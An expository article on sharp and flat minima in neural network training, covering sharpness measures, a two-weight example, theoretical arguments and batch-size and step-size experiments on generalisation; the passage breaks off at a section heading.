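# Sharp and flat minima: how an optimiser's step size shapes the solution it finds and how well that solution generalises

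## What sharp and flat minima are, and what is claimed about them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network reproduce a set of examples, and a large network can usually do this with many different settings of its weights. Researchers call such a setting flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the network's error on the examples, and sharp if small changes raise it a lot. According to a long-standing hypothesis in deep learning, large or noisy training steps lead to flat settings, and flat settings perform better on new data.

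### Training as descent on a surface

The training loss measures how badly a network fits its training examples, averaged over all of them. With the examples fixed, it depends only on the weights, so one can picture it as a surface whose height at each point is the loss for those weights. A minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Users of a network care about how it performs on examples outside the training set, which is measured by its test error (the share of wrong answers) or its test loss (the average loss). The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on training data and on new data.

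Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights the opposite way, over and over:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the training data, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which averages the gradient over a random batch of B examples. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 as the typical range of B. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of the gradient. Many training runs also use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one. Adam, an adaptive optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. It therefore takes larger steps, relative to the gradient, for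 weights whose recent gradients have been small.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight, and it describes the loss's curvature. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. At a minimum the gradient, or slope, is zero, so moving a small distance r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr².

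Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that the lowest points of a large network's loss form connected valleys, and that the Hessian of a trained network has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. Even a sharp minimum is therefore nearly flat in most directions, unlike a round bowl.

### Three measures of sharpness

For a network with a million weights, the Hessian of the loss has a million eigenvalues, and comparing two minima requires reducing them to one number. The usual choice is the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. "Sharpness" without a qualifier means this number.

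Another measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses the trace because it often tracks the stability of training better. No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so the largest one lies between the trace divided by the number of weights and the trace, which is a very wide range for a big network. For example, a minimum with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero has the same trace as a minimum with a hundred eigenvalues of 1 and the rest zero, but its largest eigenvalue is 100 times as large.

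The worst loss rise can be measured without second derivatives. It is the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the minimum, minus the loss at the minimum itself. Keskar and colleagues used a version of this because Hessian eigenvalues took too much computation for their networks. Their neighbourhood is a box that extends ε(|wᵢ| + 1) to either side of each weight wᵢ, so large weights get more room, and they divide the rise by one plus the loss at the minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the box with a ball of radius ε and shows that the measure is then roughly λε²/(2(1 + L)), where λ is the largest eigenvalue and L the loss at the minimum. For a small enough ball, the worst loss rise and the largest eigenvalue therefore rank minima of equal loss in the same order. Over a larger neighbourhood they can disagree, because the Hessian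 describes the loss only very close to the minimum.

### A network with two weights

Two weights are enough to produce both sharp and flat minima. Let the network multiply its input x by a and then by b, so that it predicts a·b·x, and let the only training example pair the input 1 with the output 1. The squared-error loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Ginsburg plots this surface without the factor ½ in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (2020). Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues study exactly this loss, for any number of weights in the product, in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023).

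Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, and these points form a hyperbola. The second derivative of the loss is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 2ab − 1, which equals 1 on the hyperbola. The Hessian there has determinant a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other equals the trace, a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the hyperbola, where the loss stays at zero.

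| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction for input x | x | x |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Highest loss within distance 0.1 | about 0.011 | about 0.50 |

The difference comes almost entirely from b. Raising b by 0.1 moves the output from 1 to 1.1 when a = 1, but from 1 to 2 when a = 10. A neighbourhood that widens with the weights, like the box used by Keskar and colleagues, reduces the contrast. For small ε, the largest increase in loss within that box is about nine times as large at the sharp point as at the flat one, compared with about fifty times for a ball of fixed radius.

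Both columns of the table describe the same function, so they would perform equally well on any test set. Multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by the same factor changes the weights and the sharpness but leaves every prediction the same. This property is called rescaling symmetry. Many ordinary networks have it too, because they are built from rectifier units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the input to such a unit doubles its output, so one can double all the weights into a hidden layer, halve all the weights out of it, and get the same function. Dinh and colleagues used this fact to prove theorems against several definitions of flatness. Purely linear networks allow even more changes of this kind because, as Xu and colleagues note, one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers without changing the function.

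Rescaling can raise a² + b² without limit but cannot lower it below 2, its value at a = b = 1. Xu and colleagues similarly split the trace of a trained network into the least possible trace for any solution of the task and an excess that depends on which solution the training method reaches. Only the excess can be attributed to the optimiser. A change of data or architecture that lowers the least possible trace will also produce flatter minima, whatever the step size.

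### The description-length argument

The oldest explanation of why flatness should help a network on new data comes from Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose best-known statement of it is *Flat Minima* (1997). They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region can be rounded coarsely and still lie inside it, while those at a sharp minimum must be specified to many digits. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe. The principle of minimum description length favours the model that gives the shortest account of the data, so by this principle a network with a short description should overfit less.

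In a shorter conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber show how to count the bits needed to specify the weights. They choose a tolerable training error and place a box around the minimum, with one dimension per weight, so that the error stays tolerable throughout the box. If weight wᵢ can move by Δwᵢ in either direction, specifying it takes −log Δwᵢ bits plus a constant. Doubling Δwᵢ saves one bit, and the total number of bits depends on the volume of the box.

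That count behaves differently from the largest eigenvalue, as the a·b·x network shows. Suppose the output may differ from 1 by up to 0.1. At a = b = 1, each weight can then move by about 0.05. At a = 10, b = 0.1, a can move by about 0.5 and b by only 0.005. Writing down b now takes 3.3 more bits and writing down a takes 3.3 fewer, so the two descriptions are equally long even though the second minimum is fifty times sharper. The cancellation is exact only when there are equal numbers of weights on both sides of the rescaling; Dinh and colleagues show that the volume changes when layers differ in size. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, also points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not think flatness alone guaranteed a short description. The minimum also had to be equally flat for each weight, a condition that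 brief summaries tend to omit.

The argument assumes that short descriptions go with good generalisation, and it measures the description length of every weight on the same fixed grid. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also assume "closeness", meaning that each minimum of the training error lies near weights that would also be likely after training on the full relation behind the data. Without this assumption, the training set would give no information about that relation. They further assume that one can model the relation without knowing every weight exactly. Dinh and colleagues object that the 1997 derivation relies on strong approximations, including a discrete set of possible functions.

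### The shifted-loss picture

A simpler intuition treats the test loss as the training loss moved slightly sideways. Training stops at the bottom of the training curve, which is a little way up the side of the test curve. In a wide valley the difference in height is small, and in a narrow one it is large. Keskar and colleagues draw this as a sketch in one dimension. *ZENITH* (2026), a paper on a new optimiser, writes it as a bound:

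test loss − training loss ≤ ½ λ ‖Δ‖²

where λ is the largest eigenvalue and Δ the shift. The derivation replaces the test loss at the minimum with the training loss at the shifted weights and expands to second order. It therefore assumes that the two surfaces have the same shape and the same depth, and that the shift is small. To conclude that the flatter of two minima has the lower test loss, one must also assume that the shift is about equally long at both.

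Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, assume only that each minimum of the training loss has a minimum of the test loss near it, not that the two have identical shapes. The test loss at the trained weights is then approximately the test loss at that nearby minimum plus ½ sᵀCs, where s is the shift between the two minima and C is the Hessian of the test loss, so only curvature along the shift matters. Because nobody knows the shift's direction during training, they think low curvature in every direction is a sensible aim.

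The length of the shift is a weak point in this argument because it can differ between minima. When Bradley and colleagues trained two image classifiers at different ratios of step size to batch size, a higher ratio gave lower curvature in both, but the shift grew longer in VGG16 and shorter in ResNet10. In the a·b·x network, a shorter shift at the sharp minimum fully offsets its higher curvature. If the correct output on new data is 1.1 instead of 1, the nearest point with ab = 1.1 is about 0.07 away from a = b = 1 and about 0.01 away from a = 10, b = 0.1. The second minimum has roughly fifty times the curvature but a shift about one seventh as long, so the test loss is 0.005 at both. Bradley and colleagues prove more generally that rescaling changes the shift s and the curvature C together and leaves sᵀCs unchanged.

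### Two links, two bodies of evidence

The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that a larger step size η, or a smaller batch size B, leads training to a flatter minimum. The second is that, of two minima with the same training loss, the flatter one generalises better, so its test error is lower. Keskar and colleagues made both claims when they attributed the weaker test results of large-batch training to sharp minima.

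Either claim can hold without the other. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum sharper than 2/η, so with η = 0.1 it can come to rest at a = b = 1 but not at a = 10, b = 0.1. Step size therefore limits how sharp the solution can be in that network, but flatness makes no difference to the predictions. In a larger network, different minima can compute different functions, and the claim that flatness is linked to generalisation is about those differences. Any measure of sharpness reflects both those differences and differences due to rescaling alone.

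An experiment in which larger steps lead to both flatter minima and lower test error therefore doesn't show that flatness lowered the error. The larger steps might improve generalisation in some other way and produce flatter minima as a side effect. Testing whether flatness improves generalisation requires changing flatness without changing anything else about the solution, which is hard. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried a direct test by adding their bit count to the training error as a penalty. On a noisy classification task where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%, ten ordinary networks finished 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that rate, while ten networks trained with the penalty finished at most 0.25 points above it. This experiment did not test the effect of step size, and it did not isolate the effect of flatness, because the penalty also switched off unnecessary units and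 inputs.

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) found that lower sharpness and better generalisation do not always occur together. Larger step sizes lowered sharpness at every batch size they tried, but the generalisation benefit sometimes vanished when the batches were large. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, improved generalisation without consistently lowering sharpness.

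The link between step size and flatness is also disputed. Xu and colleagues solve the case of a deep linear network with noisy labels, where SGD with small steps selects the minimum at which the gradient varies least from batch to batch. That is the flattest minimum only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. With unequal noise, SGD ends at a sharper minimum, which can be arbitrarily sharp even though much flatter ones fit the data equally well. They find the same tendency in small nonlinear networks and transformers. Huang and Deng still judge that SGD noise typically favours flat regions, and treat unequal label noise as a case where it can favour sharp ones instead.

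## Experiments that change the batch size or the step size

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to train one network several times, changing only the batch size or the step size, and compare the results. Keskar and colleagues did this for the batch size in the paper where the modern claim originated. Their motive was practical, because large batches shorten training by letting many processors share the work, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on new data.

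### Small batches against very large ones

Keskar and colleagues ran the experiment on six classifiers. Two were fully connected networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for speech sounds (TIMIT). The other four were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. They trained a shallow and a deep one on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 10 classes, and the same pair on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained each of the six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. They used Adam throughout, repeated every setting from five random starting points, and trained until the loss stopped improving.

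The table gives their averages. Its sharpness columns show the largest rise in loss within the box defined earlier, as a percentage, for ε = 0.001. The search for this maximum used ten iterations of an optimisation routine, so the true values may be higher.

| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
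| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

In every row of the table, the large batch gives a sharper minimum and lower test accuracy. Training accuracy was high for both batch sizes, and test accuracy did not peak and then decline during training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. However, a larger increase in sharpness does not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST the large-batch minimum is about 170 times sharper and test accuracy is 0.22 percentage points lower, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network the minimum is only nine times sharper and accuracy is 3.1 points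 lower. Accuracy has more room to fall on some tasks than on others, so this mismatch does not refute the hypothesis. The table supports a link between sharper minima and lower test accuracy, but it does not show how much accuracy falls for a given increase in sharpness.

Keskar and colleagues also drew the contrast. They took a small-batch solution and a large-batch solution, and plotted the loss along the straight line through both, at the weights αw_large + (1 − α)w_small for α between −1 and 2. The loss rose much more steeply around the large-batch end, and a curved path between the solutions gave the same impression. (Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each update, can reverse the contrast in such plots.)

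Their explanation was that the noise in small-batch gradients knocks the weights out of narrow basins until they reach one wide enough to hold them. To test this, they trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), saved the weights after each epoch, and ran 100 epochs of large-batch training from each saved point. The runs that started from the first few epochs produced networks as sharp and inaccurate as before, but those that started later ended in flatter minima and had better test accuracy. The batch size at the end of training therefore matters less than what happened earlier. This fits the idea that the noisy phase finds a wide basin, but it fits equally well with any other explanation in which many small-batch updates do something useful.

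Keskar and colleagues do not report the step size for either batch size, and they do not mention retuning it for the large one. If they used the same step size for both, their comparison may partly measure how badly a step size chosen for small batches suits large ones.

### Too few updates

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 196 updates at a batch size of 256 and only 10 at a batch size of 5,000. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the accuracy gap to this difference in updates. They trained with momentum SGD on batches of 4,096, compared the results with batches of 128 (256 for one network), and then added three corrections one after another.

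"Train longer, generalize better" (Hoffer et al., 2017) changed large-batch training in three ways. The first was to multiply the step size by the square root of the ratio of the large batch size to the small one, which is about 5.7 for batches of 4,096 and 128. The noise in a single update has a covariance proportional to η²/B, where η is the step size and B is the batch size, so this scaling keeps the covariance at its small-batch level. The second was to compute batch normalisation statistics over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch. The third was to lengthen the schedule until the large-batch run made as many updates as the small-batch one, which takes 32 times as many epochs at these batch sizes.

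| Validation accuracy | Small batch | Large batch | With larger steps | With grouped normalisation too | With as many updates too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| Shallow network, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

Across all six networks, the larger step size alone closed between 16% and 60% of the gap. After all three corrections, every large-batch network was more accurate than its small-batch counterpart or within 0.13 points of it. Large batches therefore do not inevitably make a network less accurate, which is strong evidence against the simplest reading of the 2016 experiment. However, Hoffer and colleagues did not try the longer schedule without the larger steps, so the share of the gap that each correction closed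 may depend on the order in which they were added.

Matching the number of updates gives up the time that large batches were supposed to save. According to Hoffer and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues (2017) recovered that time in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, training a ResNet much faster with large batches on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Goyal and colleagues raised the step size in proportion to the batch size, after a warm-up phase at the start of training.

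Hoffer and colleagues found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. They argued informally that the weights must travel at least a distance d to reach a minimum of width d, so a run with few updates would stop before it could reach a wide minimum. They acknowledge that this argument assumes flat minima matter, and they report no measurements of sharpness that could check it.

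Their other observations are consistent with an explanation that does not involve flatness. Continuing at a high step size improved the final accuracy even after the validation error had stopped changing, which is when the usual advice is to lower the step size. Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro (2017) later analysed logistic regression, a linear classifier, on data that a straight boundary can separate. In this setting, the weights grow as log t after t updates, and the boundary slowly turns towards the position that leaves the widest margin between the classes. More updates therefore improve the classifier long after it has fitted every training example. Li, Wei and Ma (2019) offer another such explanation, in which a large initial step size changes the order in which a network learns the patterns in its data.

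### The ratio of step size to batch size

Scaling the step size η with the square root of the batch size B keeps the noise in one update constant, because that noise is proportional to η²/B. However, a larger η also reduces the number of updates needed to cover a given distance, which is roughly proportional to 1/η. The noise accumulated over that distance is therefore proportional to η²/B × 1/η = η/B, which stays constant if η is scaled in direct proportion to B.

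Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) argued in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* that the outcome of training depends on the ratio of step size to batch size. On this view, halving the batch size has the same effect as doubling the step size. Bradley and colleagues measured lower curvature at higher ratios, which fits this view.

Scaling the step size in proportion to the batch size has given mixed results. Hoffer and colleagues found that it worked less well than the square-root rule on CIFAR-10, and they cite later work in which it did less well for other ImageNet networks. The theory behind the ratio of step size to batch size, η/B, also assumes very small steps. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) assumes a particular form for the gradient noise, with a strength of exactly η/B. In the paper's tests, the noise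 had the predicted shape but not the predicted strength. The ratio seems to be a useful approximation for moderate settings rather than a law.

A smaller experiment by Hoffer and colleagues helps separate the effect of noise from the effect of step length. They multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with an average of one, instead of enlarging the steps. This restored the small-batch noise without changing the average update. It performed about as well as the larger step size, so extra noise was enough in their networks. Other kinds of randomness, such as dropout (switching off random units during training) and random errors in the labels, did not help to close the gap.

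However, batch noise is not necessary to match the accuracy of SGD. Geiping and colleagues (2022) did so with full-batch training, which has no batch noise, by adding explicit regularisation (extra terms in the training objective).

### Step size without batch noise

Full-batch training also lets researchers study the step size alone. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) trained more than a dozen kinds of network with full batches, using at least 20 step sizes for each. Their standard network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Within each configuration, every run started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss, so differences between the results can't be due to the starting weights or the final training loss.

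For comparison, they computed gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps, and recorded the highest sharpness s along it. The critical step size is 2/s. Below it, changing the step size barely affected the sharpness of the solution or the size of its weights. Above it, gradient descent could no longer follow the path to its end, because with step size η it cannot settle where sharpness exceeds 2/η. If s is 100, for example, the critical step size is 0.02, and a run with step size 0.04 has to finish at a sharpness of about 50 or less.

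The measured sharpness followed the 2/η curve closely for networks trained on squared error and fell below it for networks trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights also fell as the step size grew, so the scale of the weights does not fully explain the drop. This is clean evidence that step size affects flatness, at least in small networks.

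As sharpness fell, the norm of the weights (their overall size) generally rose. A small norm is also a popular explanation of good generalisation, so larger steps improve one supposedly helpful property and worsen another. In some wide MNIST networks, however, the norm fell and then levelled off, and when the starting weights were ten times their usual size, it fell as the step size grew.

Test loss did not simply follow either property. It was lowest at an intermediate step size in about half of nearly fifty configurations, though Matveev and colleagues mark some of these cases as inconclusive. In most of the others it was lowest at the largest step sizes, and in no clear case was it lowest at the smallest. Some reduction in sharpness therefore accompanied better generalisation in every clear case, but in many configurations the flattest solution did not generalise best.

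A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, and the true relation is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, so the ideal coefficients are 1 and 1. The only training example has inputs 0.5 and 3 and target 1. Many pairs of coefficients fit it exactly, and the formulas of Matveev and colleagues give these values for three of them:

| | Smallest weights | Best on new data | Flattest |
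| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficients of x₁ and x₂ | 0 and 0.33 | 0.86 and 0.19 | 2 and 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.33 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Sharpness | 12 | 7.7 | 2 |
| Expected test loss | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.50 |

The solution with the smallest weights relies entirely on the large input, where a small coefficient is enough, whereas the flattest solution relies entirely on the small input, because changing that weight moves the output less. Each ignores half of the true relation. Tiny steps lead to the solution in the left column. A step size above 2/12, or about 0.17, rules that solution out, and one near 0.26 forces training close to the best solution. Still larger steps would also exclude the best solution, but in this model gradient descent often diverges before test loss gets much worse. Matveev and colleagues suggest that this may be why many of their real networks show no upturn in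 test loss.

The ranking depends on the task. In a classification problem with two training points, the same researchers found that the flattest classifier did better on new data than the one with the widest margin.

### A case where larger steps do harm

*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) describes a setting in which larger steps lead to flatter minima but worse predictions. Length generalisation is a model's ability to handle sequences longer than those in its training data. Several recurrent language models, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of fixed size, are poor at it.

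Kamber and Parhi studied the simplest network of this kind. Its memory is a list of 128 numbers. At each step the network multiplies the memory by a matrix W₁, adds a contribution from the new input, and predicts the next input from the result. They trained it on only the first few observations of each of 16,384 sequences from a simulated physical system, with a training horizon of 4, 8 or 16 steps. They used full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size, gave every run the same starting weights, and trained until the loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of the lowest possible value, which they could calculate.

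With a memory this large and enough data, all the minima make identical predictions up to the training horizon and differ only after it. Any difference in test error therefore comes from which minimum the optimiser reached, not from how well it fitted the data. Most experiments on flatness have difficulty separating these two causes.

Kamber and Parhi then tested the networks on 4,096 new sequences of 10,000 steps and compared their error with that of the best possible predictor. Runs with step sizes η of 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability, the phase in which sharpness hovers near 2/η, and predicted almost optimally. Every run that finished training at the edge failed on long sequences, with an error that either settled above the optimum or grew without limit. Among these runs, larger steps made the failure worse, even though they led to flatter minima.

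This happens because of the eigenvalues of W₁. An input from i time steps ago affects the current prediction through the i-th power of W₁. If an eigenvalue that influences the predictions is even slightly larger than 1 in absolute value, old inputs gain weight instead of fading. For example, 1.01 to the power 10,000 is about 10⁴³. Training with larger step sizes led to larger eigenvalues. Kamber and Parhi conjecture that W₁ tends to have larger eigenvalues at the flattest available minima, so that a limit on sharpness excludes the solutions in which old inputs fade.

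This result is a counterexample to the general rule that flatter solutions do better, but it doesn't predict how large language models will behave. The network is linear, the experiment has no batch noise, and an earlier study of transformers, the main architecture for language models, found that large steps improved length generalisation. Most studies of ordinary test error that Kamber and Parhi cite also found that large steps do better.

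### From the setting to flatness

These experiments show that the batch size and the step size affect test error, sometimes by several percentage points, but they don't show that flatness causes the effect, because other things changed along with flatness. In the 2016 experiment, small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as large-batch ones. Hoffer and colleagues changed the number of updates, and in Matveev and colleagues' work the weight norm changed along with the sharpness.

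Keskar and colleagues tried several remedies for large-batch training, and their results suggest that flatness does not explain the whole effect of batch size on generalisation. If it did, a remedy should work only when it makes the minima flat. When they trained the deep CIFAR-100 network on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the images, it reached 65.88% accuracy with large batches and 63.05% with small ones. The large-batch network's sharpness was still 271, compared with 12.83 for the small-batch network trained on the original images. These two sharpness values are not strictly comparable, because the altered images also change the loss surface.

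Another remedy was to take several optimisation steps on each large batch, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights, without changing the data. On the TIMIT speech task, this raised large-batch test accuracy from 59.45% to 61.94%, while sharpness rose from 311 to 928.

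## Pictures of the loss surface

A network with a million weights has a loss surface over a million dimensions, but a plot can show only one or two of them, so every picture of the surface is a slice through it. Keskar and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight line between a small-batch and a large-batch solution, and their plot looks like a wide valley next to a narrow one. Later work showed that the widths of the valleys and the barrier between them depend heavily on the choice of slice.

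### Lines and slices

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, introduced the line plot that Keskar and colleagues later used. They plotted the loss along a straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights, and it fell smoothly in nearly all of their models. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed this for MNIST, but found that in larger networks the loss stayed high until close to the trained weights. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, the starting weights, the optimiser and the architecture, and found that the shape of the loss curve was a poor guide to how test accuracy changed.

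The straight line between two trained networks usually crosses a barrier of high loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used the a·b·x network to show that such a barrier does not always separate the two solutions. The points a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 lie on the same hyperbola of perfect solutions, so moving along it from one to the other never raises the loss. The straight line between them leaves the hyperbola. Halfway along the line, a is 5.5 and b is 0.55, the output is about 3.03 instead of 1, and the loss is 2.05.

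A slice requires only one solution, w*. It plots the loss at w* + αδ for a range of values of α, where δ is a random direction. Adding a second random direction, ε, gives a surface, with the loss plotted at w* + αδ + βε for a range of values of α and β.

### A contrast that weight decay reverses

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192. Their first line plot agreed with Keskar and colleagues' finding, with a wide loss curve around the small-batch solution and a steep one around the large-batch solution. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, the small-batch solution looked much sharper than the large-batch one, although it still had the lower test error.

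The size of the weights explains this result. Both runs lasted the same number of epochs, so the small-batch run made 64 times as many updates. Without weight decay, the weights grew throughout training and ended up larger in the small-batch network. With weight decay, the extra updates shrank that network's weights more, so they ended up smaller. When Li and colleagues plotted the size of the weights against the number of updates instead of epochs, the weights in both runs changed at the same pace.

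Because VGG-9 uses batch normalisation, multiplying all of a filter's weights by ten doesn't change the network's predictions, but it changes the plot a lot. Adding 0.1 to a weight of 0.1 doubles it, while adding 0.1 to a weight of 1 increases it by only a tenth. A network with small weights therefore looks sharper than one with large weights in any plot that moves all weights by a fixed distance, even if both networks compute the same function.

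### Filter normalisation

Li and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the random direction. They draw a direction d from a Gaussian distribution and then replace the part of it that belongs to filter j of layer i:

dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖wᵢⱼ‖

Here wᵢⱼ is the weights of that filter and ‖·‖ is length. In a fully connected layer, a filter is the set of weights leading into one unit. Each part of the direction now has the same length as the filter it changes, so α = 0.1 changes every filter by 10% of its length, whether its weights are large or small.

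In the a·b·x network, each weight is its own filter. Adding 0.1 to both weights gives a loss of 0.022 at a = b = 1 and 0.52 at a = 10, b = 0.1, so the second minimum looks far sharper. Raising both weights by 10% instead gives an output of 1.21 and a loss of 0.022 at both minima, as it should, because they represent the same function.

Filter normalisation only partly corrects for rescaling in networks without batch normalisation. It accounts for rescaling a whole layer against the next, but not for rescaling a single hidden unit. Rescaling a unit changes just one weight in each filter of the next layer, whereas the formula uses only the filter's total length.

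In the corrected plots of VGG-9, the large-batch solutions still looked sharper, but only modestly. The order of sharpness now matched the order of test error, with and without weight decay. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, and their line plots of it were misleading in the same way. Its test errors were:

| | SGD, batch 128 | SGD, batch 4,096 | Adam, batch 128 | Adam, batch 4,096 |
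| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weight decay | 8.26% | 13.93% | 9.55% | 14.30% |
| Weight decay of 0.0005 | 5.89% | 10.59% | 7.67% | 12.36% |

The large batch does 4.7 to 5.7 percentage points worse than the small batch in all four comparisons. If flatness explains this, the small-batch solution must be flatter in all four, which an uncorrected line plot can't establish.

The match between corrected sharpness and test error is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that flat minima generalise. In the VGG-9 comparison, the large-batch networks made far fewer updates, which is the problem Hoffer and colleagues identified. The evidence is also somewhat circular. Li and colleagues considered normalising whole layers instead of filters, and preferred filters partly because the layer version made one solution look flatter than another that generalised better. Since they chose the measure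 partly because it agrees with test error, the agreement isn't independent support for the claim.

Bain (2021), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets*, used the same method and did not find the correlation. He trained a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing with batch sizes from 2 to 16,000. The minima were flat at the smallest batch sizes, became sharper as the batches grew, and were flat again at the largest. Performance was best at batch sizes between 160 and 1,600. However, the flat minima at both extremes were also shallow, with a higher loss at the bottom. The hypothesis is about minima with equal training loss, so this result counts more against using the plots as a general guide to performance than against the hypothesis.

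### Depth, skip connections and width

The most striking pictures by Li and colleagues compare ResNets with and without skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output so that signals can bypass those layers. With the connections, the slices looked like smooth bowls at every depth. Without them, the surface of the 20-layer network still looked smooth, but those of the 56-layer and 110-layer networks were jagged and very steep.

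| Layers | Training error, with skips | Training error, without | Test error, with skips | Test error, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.29% | 0.56% | 7.37% | 8.18% |
| 56 | 0.05% | 0.70% | 5.89% | 10.83% |
| 110 | 0.04% | 8.73% | 5.79% | 16.44% |

The pictures of the 110-layer network mainly illustrate how hard it is to train. Removing its skip connections raised test error by 10.7 points and training error by 8.7 points, so most of the extra test error came from a failure to fit the training data. The 56-layer pair is better evidence about generalisation, because both versions fit the training data well and their test errors differ by almost five points. However, the two versions differ in architecture as well as flatness, and the one without skip connections needed a starting step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

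Width had a similar effect. Networks with two, four or eight times as many filters per layer had smoother and flatter slices, and lower test error. Again, flatness changed with the architecture, not the optimiser.

### Plots of the training path

Random directions are poor axes for plotting the path the weights take during training. Two random directions in n dimensions are almost perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about √(2/(πn)) in size, or 0.0008 for a million weights. If the path runs mainly along a few directions, a random plane captures almost none of its movement.

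Li and colleagues therefore used the optimiser's path to choose the plane. They saved the weights after each epoch, subtracted the final weights from each set, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions with the most variation. For VGG-9, those two directions accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path. With small batches and weight decay, the path eventually turned almost parallel to the contours of the loss and circled the solution while the step size was large. When the step size dropped, the path bent inwards and the weights settled.

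This fits the idea that large, noisy steps keep the weights from settling in a narrow place, but it does not show that they finally settled somewhere flatter than the alternatives. A smooth path can also be an artefact of projection. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted random walks, which involve no loss surface, by their progress towards the endpoint and their distance from the straight line to it. In high dimensions, the walks all traced nearly the same smooth curve.

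### What a random slice hides

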